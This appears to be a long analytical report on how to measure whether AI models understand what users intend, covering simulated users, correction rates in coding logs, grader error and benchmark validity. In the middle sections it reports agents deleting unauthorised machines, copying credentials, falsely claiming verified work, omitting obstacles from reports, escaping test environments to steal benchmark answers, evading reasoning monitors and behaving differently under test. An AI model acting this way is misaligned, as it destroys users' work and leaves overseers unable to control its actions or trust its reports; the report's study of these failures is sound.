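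The simulated users also matched some people better than others. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and its results with simulated users were further from its results with the second group. A model that improves with simulated users may therefore help people less if they write differently from those users.

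The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. In the conversations with people, they blamed the customer alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures. Some of these people had probably overlooked part of their script, and customers returning their own purchases are less likely to miss such details. But real customers also forget details and misunderstand questions, and an agent that understands people well should notice when they do.

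Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than people did. Their answers also varied much less than people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Simulated patients and people named the right conditions in different scenarios, so subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated results wouldn't have corrected them.

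### Combining the two

The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues each used only one agent when comparing simulated users with people, so neither shows that simulated users rank competing models incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same.

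The smaller set still has to be fairly large if the models perform similarly. With 600 responses per model, as in the medical trial, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 1,550 responses per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 43 to 48 per cent. By the time a study of that size is published, a later model may have replaced the newer one it tested.

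## Records of real use and of actions the user did not want

Logs of ordinary use record what people do with a model when they aren't following a script. Developers can start collecting them the day a new model comes out, without waiting for a trial. But users rarely write down exactly what they wanted, so researchers have to infer misunderstandings from what users do next.

### Traces of a misunderstanding

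The clearest sign that a model misunderstood the user is a correction, such as "no, I meant the other file". Users may also rephrase a request, stop the model while it is working, undo its edits or leave the conversation, but they can do any of these for other reasons. Someone may rephrase a question because she has thought of a better one, and someone who leaves may have what she needs or may have lost patience.

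Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by cause. In 32 per cent of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, the user already had enough help, and in 5 per cent, the user changed the requirements. Most interruptions therefore aren't clear signs of a misunderstanding, and even in the first group, some users supplied facts that Claude may have had no way of knowing.

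### From messages to a rate

Researchers use a classifier to count such traces in thousands of conversations. It is usually a language model with written rules for labelling each message. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, defines pushback as correcting the agent, interrupting it, or redirecting the work because of something it did. Answering the agent's question, giving it the next step or adding information it couldn't have had doesn't count. The classifier must also consider what the agent had just done, rather than rely on the user's tone alone.

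Here is how those rules would apply to an invented conversation with the tenant:

| What the model had just done | What the tenant does next | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened her email and dropped the deadline | Writes "No, I meant shorter, not without the date" | Corrected |
| Put the deadline back | Asks for a German version | No pushback |
| Asked whether the German should be formal | Answers "formal" | No pushback |
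| Started rewriting her lease as well | Stops it | Interrupted |
| Produced a stiff translation | Gives up on the email and asks for notes for a phone call | Redirected |
| Wrote the notes | Adds that Mr Berger has just offered half the money | No pushback |

Three of the user's six responses are pushback, a rate of 50 per cent. A researcher who counts only corrections gets 17 per cent, and one who measures the share of conversations with any pushback gets 100 per cent. Two studies of the same logs can therefore report very different rates.

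The classifier's mistakes can also make progress look smaller than it is. If a share *r* of messages are corrections, and the classifier catches a share *s* of them but wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the measured rate is *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*). For example, if the classifier catches 80 per cent of corrections and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other messages, a true rate of 10 per cent is measured as 12.5 per cent. If a new model halves the true rate to 5 per cent, the measured rate falls to 8.75 per cent, a drop of only 30 per cent.

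### Public conversations with chatbots

Researchers often study two public sets of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, while LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the arena, where people went to test models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the arena's conversations as shorter, with more odd cases and ill-defined tasks. If users corrected a model in one set more often than a different model in the other, the reason may just be that the two sets had different users.

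*WildReward* (2026) sorts WildChat users' replies into five levels of satisfaction and uses them to train a model that scores answers. Some angry replies are misleading because users often object when a model rightly refuses a request. Neutral replies are also hard to classify, so *WildReward* counts one as positive if it closely resembles an approving message from the same user within two turns. This rule added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29 per cent.

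The rule makes sense for a user who is happily exploring a subject, but similar messages in quick succession can also come from a user who keeps rephrasing a request because the model hasn't understood it. A classifier will miss some of these failures if it treats similarity as a sign of interest, and will report some that didn't happen if it treats similarity as a sign of frustration.

### Coding sessions

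Coding agents leave fuller records, because the logs can show which of their edits the programmer kept. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code pushed back in 45.7 per cent of turns and interrupted it in 4.5 per cent. A model judge gave 87.5 per cent of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so much of the pushback evidently occurs in sessions that turn out reasonably well.

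Programmers kept about 59 per cent of the agents' code in the versions they saved to their projects. In an earlier release of the collection, with about 6,000 sessions, Tang and colleagues found that the figure was 44 per cent and that users pushed back in 41 per cent of turns. Between the two releases, users kept more of the agents' code, which looks like progress, but also objected more often, which looks like a step back. However, the newer release also covers more programmers and projects.

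In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined that earlier release with logs from another tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. They had GPT‑5.4 read each session and record every breakdown that a programmer had complained about, with quotations as evidence. A second pass discarded 46 per cent of the records. In many of these, GPT‑5.4 had recorded something the agent did that the programmer hadn't complained about. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 records and judged 93 per cent to be real.

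These were the main kinds of breakdown. One episode can belong to several.

| Kind | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 38.3% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading intent | 27.0% | Building endless scrolling when the programmer wanted separate pages |
| Misreporting its work | 22.6% | Announcing that a feature works when it still fails |
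| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Breaking something that worked before |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming stored temporary files for an error in one file |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Taking a question as permission to change the code |

A simple count of complaints is a poor measure of how well agents understand intent, because nearly three-quarters of the episodes don't involve misread intent. In 44 per cent of the cases where an agent misread the programmer, the request had left out something important.

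The measured rate of complaints also depends heavily on what counts as a complaint. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 breakdowns per user message in command-line tools such as Claude Code. This is about a ninth of the rate of pushback that Baumann and colleagues found, although many of the sessions came from the same collection. Tang and colleagues recorded each breakdown once, however often the programmer complained about it, and kept only well-supported cases.

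The number of breakdowns per message fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, command-line tools made up a growing share of sessions, and their rate was much lower than the 0.132 breakdowns per message that Tang and colleagues found in code editors. If command-line tools went from 20 to 80 per cent of all messages, the average would fall from 0.116 to 0.067 even if neither kind of tool improved.

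The share of breakdowns that involved misread intent fell overall, but within each kind of tool it rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. Tang and colleagues also couldn't compare models, because one source didn't record which model the programmer used, and nearly 95 per cent of the labelled responses in the other came from Claude models.

### Why a falling correction rate is ambiguous

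Even if the mix of tools stays the same, users may correct a new model less because they have learned to write better prompts, as people did with DALL‑E 3. They may also have given up on correcting it. A programmer who just fixes the agent's code leaves no complaint in the chat, and Tang and colleagues excluded such cases for that reason. Someone who abandons the tool disappears from later logs, which then come from the users it suits best.

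Users may also notice fewer problems. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the saved code, programmers kept 65 per cent of what it wrote, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents' code may have been better or the users less careful. Less careful users seem to be at least part of the explanation, because code saved in vibe-coding sessions introduced about three times as many detectable security flaws per line. Vibe coding grew from under 20 per cent of sessions to over 50 per cent in eight months, and that growth alone could raise the share of code that users keep.

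Harder work can hide an improvement. Suppose users correct an old model on 10 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones, and a fifth of their tasks are hard. The overall correction rate is 14 per cent. A new model needs correcting on only 7 per cent of easy tasks and 21 per cent of hard ones, so users trust it with more hard tasks, which now make up three-fifths of the total. The overall rate rises to 15.4 per cent, although the new model is better at both kinds of task.

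Users' experience also affects how often they interrupt a model. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions in Claude Code interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. New users more often approve each action in advance, while experienced users more often let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A launch that attracts many beginners could therefore lower the interruption rate even if the new model understands people no better.

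A fall in corrections is stronger evidence of better understanding when results also improve. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users giving up would not easily explain both changes. But the staff may have become better at using the tool, and the tool itself changed. A model that programs better also needs fewer corrections, even if it understands requests no better.

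### Actions beyond the request

Corrections matter most when an agent can delete files or use passwords, because the damage may be permanent by the time the user objects. Reports in July 2026 said that GPT‑5.6 Sol had taken destructive actions its users hadn't intended. The primary source is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT‑5.5 did, but called the absolute rates low.

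In one case, a user at OpenAI authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job couldn't read its files, Sol searched hidden stores for login credentials and copied them to another machine, which the user hadn't authorised.

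To compare the two models, OpenAI took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its staff and had both models continue from the same point. This removes the differences between users that make raw correction rates hard to interpret. Another model imitated the computer's responses so that the agents couldn't repeat real deletions. When a judge tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

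A monitoring model then rated each continuation for severity. Sol more often reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's actual use inside the company. It suspects the increase is partly due to Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use a lot. Customers who use lower settings might see a smaller difference.

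The result was more favourable in a similar replay of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30 per cent less often than GPT‑5.5. OpenAI tested several kinds of behaviour and accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm on each, so a single significant change could be due to chance. Still, a model can plausibly become more honest in a chat and more reckless as an agent, and an average over both would hide this.

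Another test measured whether a coding agent avoided overwriting the user's changes. Sol scored 0.83 and GPT‑5.5 scored 0.88, but they tied at 0.44 when the agent also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI had previously relied on extra cautionary instructions to get good scores, and it trained Sol to do without them, so part of the small gap may reflect the change in instructions.

### Misreading a request or disregarding it

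An agent that deletes the wrong machines may have misread the request. It may have thought the user wanted any three idle machines removed and that the machine numbers she gave were a mistake. Or it may have understood that she had authorised deleting only those three, and deleted others because that was the quickest way to finish. The user loses her work in both cases, but the agent misunderstood her only in the first.

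OpenAI's explanation falls between the two. The company says Sol was too eager to finish and read instructions "too permissively", treating actions as allowed unless the user had clearly forbidden them. Sol had little to misread in a third case, however, when it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it hadn't.

In July 2026, thezvi argued in *AI #178* that the main problem is that models use methods they know the user didn't intend and has even tried to block. He was writing about OpenAI agents that had escaped from their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark. It is hard to see how an agent could mistake this for what its testers wanted.

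Most cases are less clear, but a tester can vary the request. For example, an agent might look for three machines to delete, fail to find them and delete others in 12 of 100 trials. The tester then adds, "If you can't find them, stop and ask." If the number drops to 1, the agent had mostly been treating silence as permission. If it drops only to 10, the agent is either disregarding a limit it understands or losing track of it during the task. Asking the agent to restate the limit just before it acts would help distinguish the two.

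The reasoning that a model writes before it acts can also provide evidence, and OpenAI's monitor relies on it. But a model may leave out the consideration that led to its action. OpenAI concedes in its evaluation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT‑6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT‑6 Astra in some tests.

A new model might understand its users better than the old one and still take more actions they don't want, because it is more persistent or has more powerful tools. Fewer unwanted actions don't prove better understanding either, since a developer can reduce them by making the agent ask for approval before every deletion.

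### Results for GPT‑6 and GPT‑6.2

In a test of unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, OpenAI found that GPT‑6 Astra produced them 89 per cent less often than GPT‑5.6 Sol and 74.7 per cent less often than Claude Fable 5.1. These figures imply that Sol's rate was about 2.3 times Fable's. They don't show how common the outcomes were, because a fall from 50 to 5.5 per cent and one from 1 to 0.11 per cent are both reductions of 89 per cent. Extra confirmation steps and automatic review further improved the results of both OpenAI models, so the results also depend on the software around the model.

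The November 2026 results are more mixed. In a summary quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT‑6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, particularly those where the model works as an agent, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

Such an omission can make a model look better in the logs. If an agent can't open the tenant's lease, guesses what it says about the deposit and doesn't tell her, she has no reason to correct it. If the agent admits it couldn't read the lease, she will probably complain or try again, so the more honest agent would have the higher pushback rate.

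GPT‑6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT‑6 Astra of recognising that it was in a test. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate how carefully it behaves in ordinary work. thezvi therefore suspects that GPT‑6.2 Astra behaves worse than GPT‑6 Astra, despite their similar scores.

Astra scored 37.6 per cent for alignment in an outside test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, four times the previous best of 9.3 per cent, set by Claude Fable 5.2. In the statement that thezvi quotes, the firm attributes much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra kept personal data private and checked with the user before acting. Both behaviours protect users, but a model can ask permission before every risky step and still write the wrong report, so the score is compatible with reviewers' complaints that Astra struggles to work out what they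 want.

### Who can check the records

Outsiders can seldom repeat a developer's analysis, because the conversations are private and often contain personal or commercial secrets. Even Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the sessions behind their figures, so they relied on Claude's classifications, which they checked against internal data where possible. OpenAI replays only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It had also changed its method so much since GPT‑5.5 that it couldn't fairly check its earlier predictions against that model's later behavior.

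Public collections are easier to check, and Tang and colleagues have published their labels so others can recalculate the results. But the programmers in these collections chose to publish their work, and companies with confidential code are largely missing.

Public and private records don't always match where they overlap. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. In Baumann and colleagues' public sessions, it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted. The difference may come from the users, the tasks or the definition of a question, but outsiders can't tell which without Anthropic's logs.

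## Who decides what the user meant

A tester can record what the tenant typed, which email she sent and whether she complained afterwards, but cannot directly observe what she wanted when she pasted in her draft. Even she may not be able to describe it fully. Every score for intent understanding therefore measures how closely an answer matches somebody's account of what the user wanted. If that account is wrong, a model that understood the user perfectly will lose marks.

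### Four accounts of one request

An account of what the user meant can come from the person who made the request, an outside annotator who reads it later, the author of the test or a model judge. For the tenant's email, each source offers something the others don't.

| Source | What it can draw on | Where it is likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant | Her history with Mr Berger and her plans | Misses errors of law or fact; may change her mind after reading the answer |
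| An outside annotator | A fresh eye and perhaps some knowledge of tenancy law | Fills the gaps with what the annotator would have wanted |
| The test's author | The complete request, if the author deleted part of it | Treats a personal expectation as the user's |
| A model judge | The rubric and a great many typical emails from training | May misapply a criterion or reward a familiar style |

An annotator would probably like the version that opened with the deadline, and it meets a rubric that asks for a short text with the date and no threats. But if the tenant rejected it as too cold, she would be right, no matter how many annotators disagreed.

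But she is an authority on what she wants, not on whether an answer will get it for her. If a model moved the legal deadline to 14 April and she didn't notice, she would send the email, while a housing lawyer would stop her. In Google's trial of an assistant for preparing doctor's visits, clinicians' and participants' ratings weren't significantly correlated, perhaps partly because each group could see things that the other couldn't.

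A test's author can also inherit someone else's mistakes by adopting another researcher's labels, as *IntentGrasp* did.

### How far people agree

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study published by OpenAI, was designed to record why people prefer one answer to another. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each prompt. They also rated six criteria for each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. After a clean-up, the collection had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

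Some of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants favoured one criterion that rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another that calls for relevant Islamic context.

An answer's score is the sum of the criteria it meets, each weighted by its average rating and, to a lesser degree, by how many people rated it. Averaging can hide disagreement, because if half the raters gave religious context +8 and the other half −8, the average would be zero, and the criterion would count as little as one nobody cared about. A shorter version of the collection keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

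As a check on the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, with about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order. These figures probably understate how much people would agree about the tenant's email, because the prompts were on divisive subjects and the three answers to each prompt were versions of the same text, so many of the choices must have been close.

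Predicting what most people prefer is easier than predicting what one person prefers. Suppose that in every pair of answers, 70 per cent of people prefer the same one. A judge who always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time, but two randomly chosen people will agree with each other only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The judge therefore matches a person's preference more often than another person would, without knowing anything about the individual, but is still wrong for the 30 per cent who prefer the other answer.

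*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* found a similar pattern with GPT‑5.4. The model and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose which life they would prefer. GPT‑5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Choosing between lives isn't much like judging an email, but the result suggests that a model judge can be a good substitute for the average user while being a poor one for a particular user like the tenant.

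*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) estimates how much is lost by ignoring individual users' preferences. It tests ways of choosing among answers that several models had already written. Each is compared with always using the model that had the highest average value to users, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Choosing by the prompt alone won 54 per cent of the time, while choosing by the prompt and the user's preferences won 65 per cent. These win rates are predictions from estimated preferences, not results from new votes. The personalised choices came from models with lower average benchmark scores, so ranking models by one common standard can steer people away from the answers they would like best.

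*CoVal* is also a flawed guide to intent because its criteria reflect the crowd's opinions about what the user ought to want. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Under the shorter set of criteria, an answer scores higher if it challenges the stereotype and warns him about the law. That is a reasonable standard for a good answer, but it isn't his intent, so a model could understand him perfectly and still score badly. Of the five GPT‑5 models in the comparison, an internal version that more often complies with harmful requests scored lowest.

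In a less extreme case, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as any others, which may be the opposite of what this family believes. The prompts are synthetic, so there is no real parent who could clarify what "our beliefs" meant.

### When the user hasn't decided

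All four accounts assume that the user wanted something definite. A critic can object that people often don't know what they want until they see it, in which case the test measures agreement with an intention that never existed.

A woman about to open a bakery might ask a model, "Can you make me a logo?" She hasn't thought about colours or symbols. The model draws an ear of wheat, and she says, "Yes, that's exactly what I had in mind." A week later her sister says it looks like a brewery's logo, and the woman decides she wants a rolling pin instead.

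Before she saw the drawing, she would have accepted dozens of designs. Once she saw it, she had a favourite, and a week later she preferred a different one. Under a rubric written before she saw anything, the wheat drawing might fail for lacking a rolling pin, while a vote taken on the first day would count it as a complete success. Both judgments fit the evidence, because she wanted different things at different times.

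A tester could measure how much the first sketch shapes the final choice by randomly assigning which sketch each baker sees first. Suppose 60 of 100 bakers who see wheat first end up with wheat, compared with 20 of 100 who see a rolling pin first. Then for at least 40 in every 100 bakers, choosing wheat or not depended on which sketch they saw first. Those bakers can't all have had a firm preference from the start.

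This matters when comparing models because a newer model may only draw better. If its wheat is prettier, more bakers will say the logo is what they had in mind, and the model will seem to have understood them better. To separate the two, the tester could ask each baker beforehand what she would refuse to use, then ask for her verdict after she sees the logo. If the newer model gets better verdicts but its logos include things the bakers had ruled out just as often, better drawing is the likelier explanation.

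Users who haven't decided what they want may also need a different kind of answer from those who have. Three rough sketches in different styles would help the baker find out what she likes, but a model that offered them would lose points on a test that requires one finished logo.

### Failures that need no perfect answer

There may be no best logo, as the objection says, but some logos are still worse than others. If the bakery is called Rosa's and the logo reads "Rose's", the model has failed, whether or not the baker wanted a wheat motif. It has also failed if it copies a competitor's logo, or uses four colours after she has said that her printer has only black ink. She would have rejected any of these before seeing a sketch, and would still reject them a week later.

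People who disagree about the ideal answer can agree on what would spoil it. Violating one of Anthropic's background desiderata, such as keeping a programmer's code in the same language, is often a failure of this kind. A tester can count such failures without claiming to know what each user wanted.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. The agents could see personal information about the user, such as an email inbox. Eight of the models systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even when the requests were identical.

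Choosing a more expensive flight because the user seems rich may not always be a mistake. A rich traveller who asks only for a flight to Geneva may well prefer to pay more for a direct one, and an assistant that knew her would book it. But some agents still acted on the user's apparent wealth after being explicitly told to find the cheapest option. A checker can identify that failure by comparing prices, without knowing which flight she would like best. Larger and more capable models were no better overall, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect.

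Counting failures can miss differences in quality between models. Two models that both spell "Rosa's" correctly will tie, even if one nearly always draws something the baker likes and the other takes six attempts to do so. The method is better at showing that a model got worse than at ranking models that rarely fail.

### Users who write their own tests

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI released results from *LifeVal*, a test that gives users more say in what counts as success. It measures how well a model helps people complete everyday tasks, such as finding childcare, managing their finances and dealing with government paperwork.

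According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, OpenAI surveyed around 4,000 people about the help they would like. About 100 users then wrote tasks, the personal context they would give the model, and rubrics for grading the result. Contributors had to show that they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone who proposed a financial planning task, for example, needed several years' experience working with a financial adviser.

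This combines two of the four sources, since the person who makes the request also writes the test. The contributor knows which school run is impossible and which relative can't eat sugar, and doesn't have to guess what a stranger would want. But contributors wrote their rubrics to fit a test, and a rubric is hard to change once it has been handed in. A parent might realize only after reading a model's shortlist of kindergartens that she cares more about the garden than the fees. People who can prove their expertise may also describe their tasks more clearly than the average user.

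박정환 (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, extracted these scores from the charts on OpenAI's page:

| Model | Release | LifeVal score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT‑5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT‑5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT‑5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT‑6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

Astra's score of 80.6 per cent is an average reward over several attempts at each of 169 tasks, possibly with partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks Astra completed. Astra scored 93.1 per cent on the task of finding a kindergarten after a move and 98 per cent on organising volunteers before a flood.

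A rise of 31 points in nine months is large, but better understanding of people can explain only part of it. OpenAI had trained its models to use browsers and other software for tasks like these. GPT‑5.2 was also the only model that failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, according to 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's accompanying paper.

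One experiment in the paper bears more directly on intent. The models could search the user's chat history and stored memories, and also received some background to the task. When the researchers removed the background, the models did much worse. 凤凰网 takes this to mean that models still struggle to pick the one important detail out of a long history. Some details may also have been missing from the history, in which case no model could have found them.

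凤凰网 reports that OpenAI graded the answers with two graders built on GPT‑5.6, rather than having the contributors grade them. The scores therefore depended on how a model interpreted the users' rubrics. The first grader checked whether the tested model had done what it said, such as buying a ticket, and the second gave zero to any attempt that took a forbidden shortcut. Human experts did at least three rounds of review, but it is unclear from the report whether they reviewed the tasks, the grades or both.

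OpenAI had been more cautious in *GDPval* (2025), its test of professional work in 44 occupations. It relied mainly on experts to choose between pieces of work, because the tasks were hard to grade automatically. It also released 220 of the tasks, with an automatic grader that it labelled experimental. For LifeVal, outsiders have some examples and charts but, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, not the full set of tasks, the grading code or the margins of error. Even the number of tasks is uncertain, since 凤凰网 gives 148.

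### What wrong grades do to a small lead

Suppose two models each shorten 1,000 emails. The old model produces what the user wanted in 800 cases and the new model does so in 830. The grader gets 10 per cent of its grades wrong.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that really satisfy the user | 800 | 830 |
| Passes, if good and bad emails are equally hard to grade | 740 | 764 |
| Passes, if the grader likes the old model's style | 820 | 810 |

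In the second row, the grader fails a tenth of the good emails and passes a tenth of the bad ones. It fails 83 of the new model's good emails and passes 17 of its bad ones, and the model's measured lead shrinks from 30 emails to 24.

In the third row, the grader still makes exactly 100 mistakes about each model, but it is now biased towards the old model's longer explanations. It passes 60 of the old model's bad emails and fails 40 of its good ones, while it passes 40 of the new model's bad emails and fails 60 of its good ones, which puts the worse model ahead. A tester who checked only the overall error rate would find 10 per cent for both models and see nothing wrong.

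In the arena, length alone helped answers win people's votes. A model judge may have learned a similar preference from human ratings, and it may also favour answers that resemble its own. LifeVal's graders run on GPT‑5.6, one of the five models in the comparison. A general leaning towards OpenAI's models wouldn't explain Astra's lead over GPT‑5.6, because OpenAI made both, but a leaning towards GPT‑5.6's own answers could understate that lead. Testing for these biases would require judges from other companies, and the contributors themselves, to grade the same answers.

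Astra's lead of 0.6 points is worth only about one of the 169 tasks. If each model attempted each task once, and a tenth of the pass-or-fail grades were wrong at random, a model with a true lead of one task would finish behind about 41 per cent of the time. LifeVal averages several attempts, which reduces random error but wouldn't correct a grader that makes the same mistake each time. 박정환 found that the order reverses when both models use their highest reasoning setting, with GPT‑5.6 scoring 82.6 per cent and Astra 82.5.

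Long rubrics give a grader more chances to err. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a test of everyday tasks from Tencent and Fudan University, has 5,348 criteria for 405 tasks, or about 13 each. A flawless answer that had to pass all 13 criteria would fail 23 per cent of the time if the grader misjudged each one 2 per cent of the time.

### What test makers usually check

Tests of other abilities have these problems too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. (Andrew Bean also led the medical trial.) It is too early to cover LifeVal or most of the other tests of intent from 2025 and 2026, but it shows what had become normal practice by 2024.

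Of the benchmarks, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. So only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Intent is particularly hard to define. A model may pass one test of understanding if it draws the logo the baker asked for, another if she likes the result, and a third if the logo brings in customers.

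In 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks, the property being measured combined several abilities, which the review recommends measuring separately. One of its examples is a test of agents in which recognising intent is only one of the abilities tested. A single LifeVal score similarly combines finding the right detail in old chats with filling in web forms, and a new model could get better at filling in forms while getting worse at finding the right detail.

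Scoring methods also tended to suit questions with known answers. Four-fifths of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a reference answer, which works for arithmetic but hardly for designing a logo. Models judged answers in 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks, and people rated them in 13.0 per cent. Only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so most readers could not tell whether a lead like Astra's was more than chance.

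Of the papers reviewed, 53.4 per cent offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The standard for evidence was fairly low, since the review counted cases in which researchers merely suggested that their design captured users' intent better.

The reviewers didn't always agree either. Two of them read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where guessing would give 0 and perfect agreement 1. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. These were experts answering set questions about published papers, and annotators who have to work out from one line what a stranger wanted may find it even harder to agree.

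Psychologists use two checks that could also be applied to a test of intent. Its scores should agree with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not simply follow those of tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. For a test built on the tenant's email and similar requests, the first check would compare its ranking of models with the verdicts of people who bring their own emails, and the second would compare it with a ranking by, say, mathematical ability. If the test's ranking closely matched the mathematics ranking but hardly matched the users' verdicts, the test would be measuring general ability rather than how well models understand intent.

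## Comparing a new model fairly with an old one

Even a good test of intent understanding can mislead if the two models work under different conditions. A company that replaces the model in a product often changes the system prompt, tools or memory at the same time. When OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Astra, for example, it also updated the harness of its coding agent, Codex, and reported that the combination completed computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT‑5.6 Sol had. That figure doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the model.

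### Several models called GPT‑6.2

OpenAI uses the name GPT‑6.2 for more than one model, so claims about it are easy to confuse. The launch of the chat version, a variant of Sol, didn't change the models in Codex or ChatGPT Work, according to unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026). Artificial Analysis gave GPT‑6.2 Sol 57 points on its index of overall ability, but it tested the version for programmers at the maximum reasoning setting, not the chat version.

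The chat version of Sol got the higher score on difficult instructions. The harshest reviews, from Every and thezvi, are of Astra, which OpenAI released for Work, Codex and programmers. The score and the reviews are compatible, because one model can follow written conditions better than its predecessor while another stops too soon when asked to build a whole product. Neither supports a general claim about how well "GPT‑6.2" understands people.

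The older model in the comparison varies too. OpenAI compared GPT‑6.2 with GPT‑6 in chat, but its launch post for programmers and businesses compares Sol with GPT‑6.1 Sol. According to Clubic, people who chose GPT‑6 Pro in ChatGPT after the update still got GPT‑6 Astra. A tester should therefore compare the two chat models in chat and the two Astras in Codex, and report the results separately.

A model can also change without getting a new name. One user quoted by thezvi found GPT‑6.2 Astra "basically unusable" for mathematics until an update made it good. The same name can also cover different models at once. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the GPT‑5 with minimal reasoning offered to programmers was a different model from the one that answered without reasoning in ChatGPT, so a test of one couldn't show how well the other understood people.

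### Reasoning effort

A model that reasons longer before it answers has more chances to notice what a request leaves out, so comparing a new model at its highest reasoning setting with an old one at its lowest is unfair. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports that the chat version of GPT‑6.2 beat GPT‑6 at all four reasoning levels in a test of web searches. This is better evidence than a single pair of scores, but the test measured how well the models found information rather than how well they understood requests.

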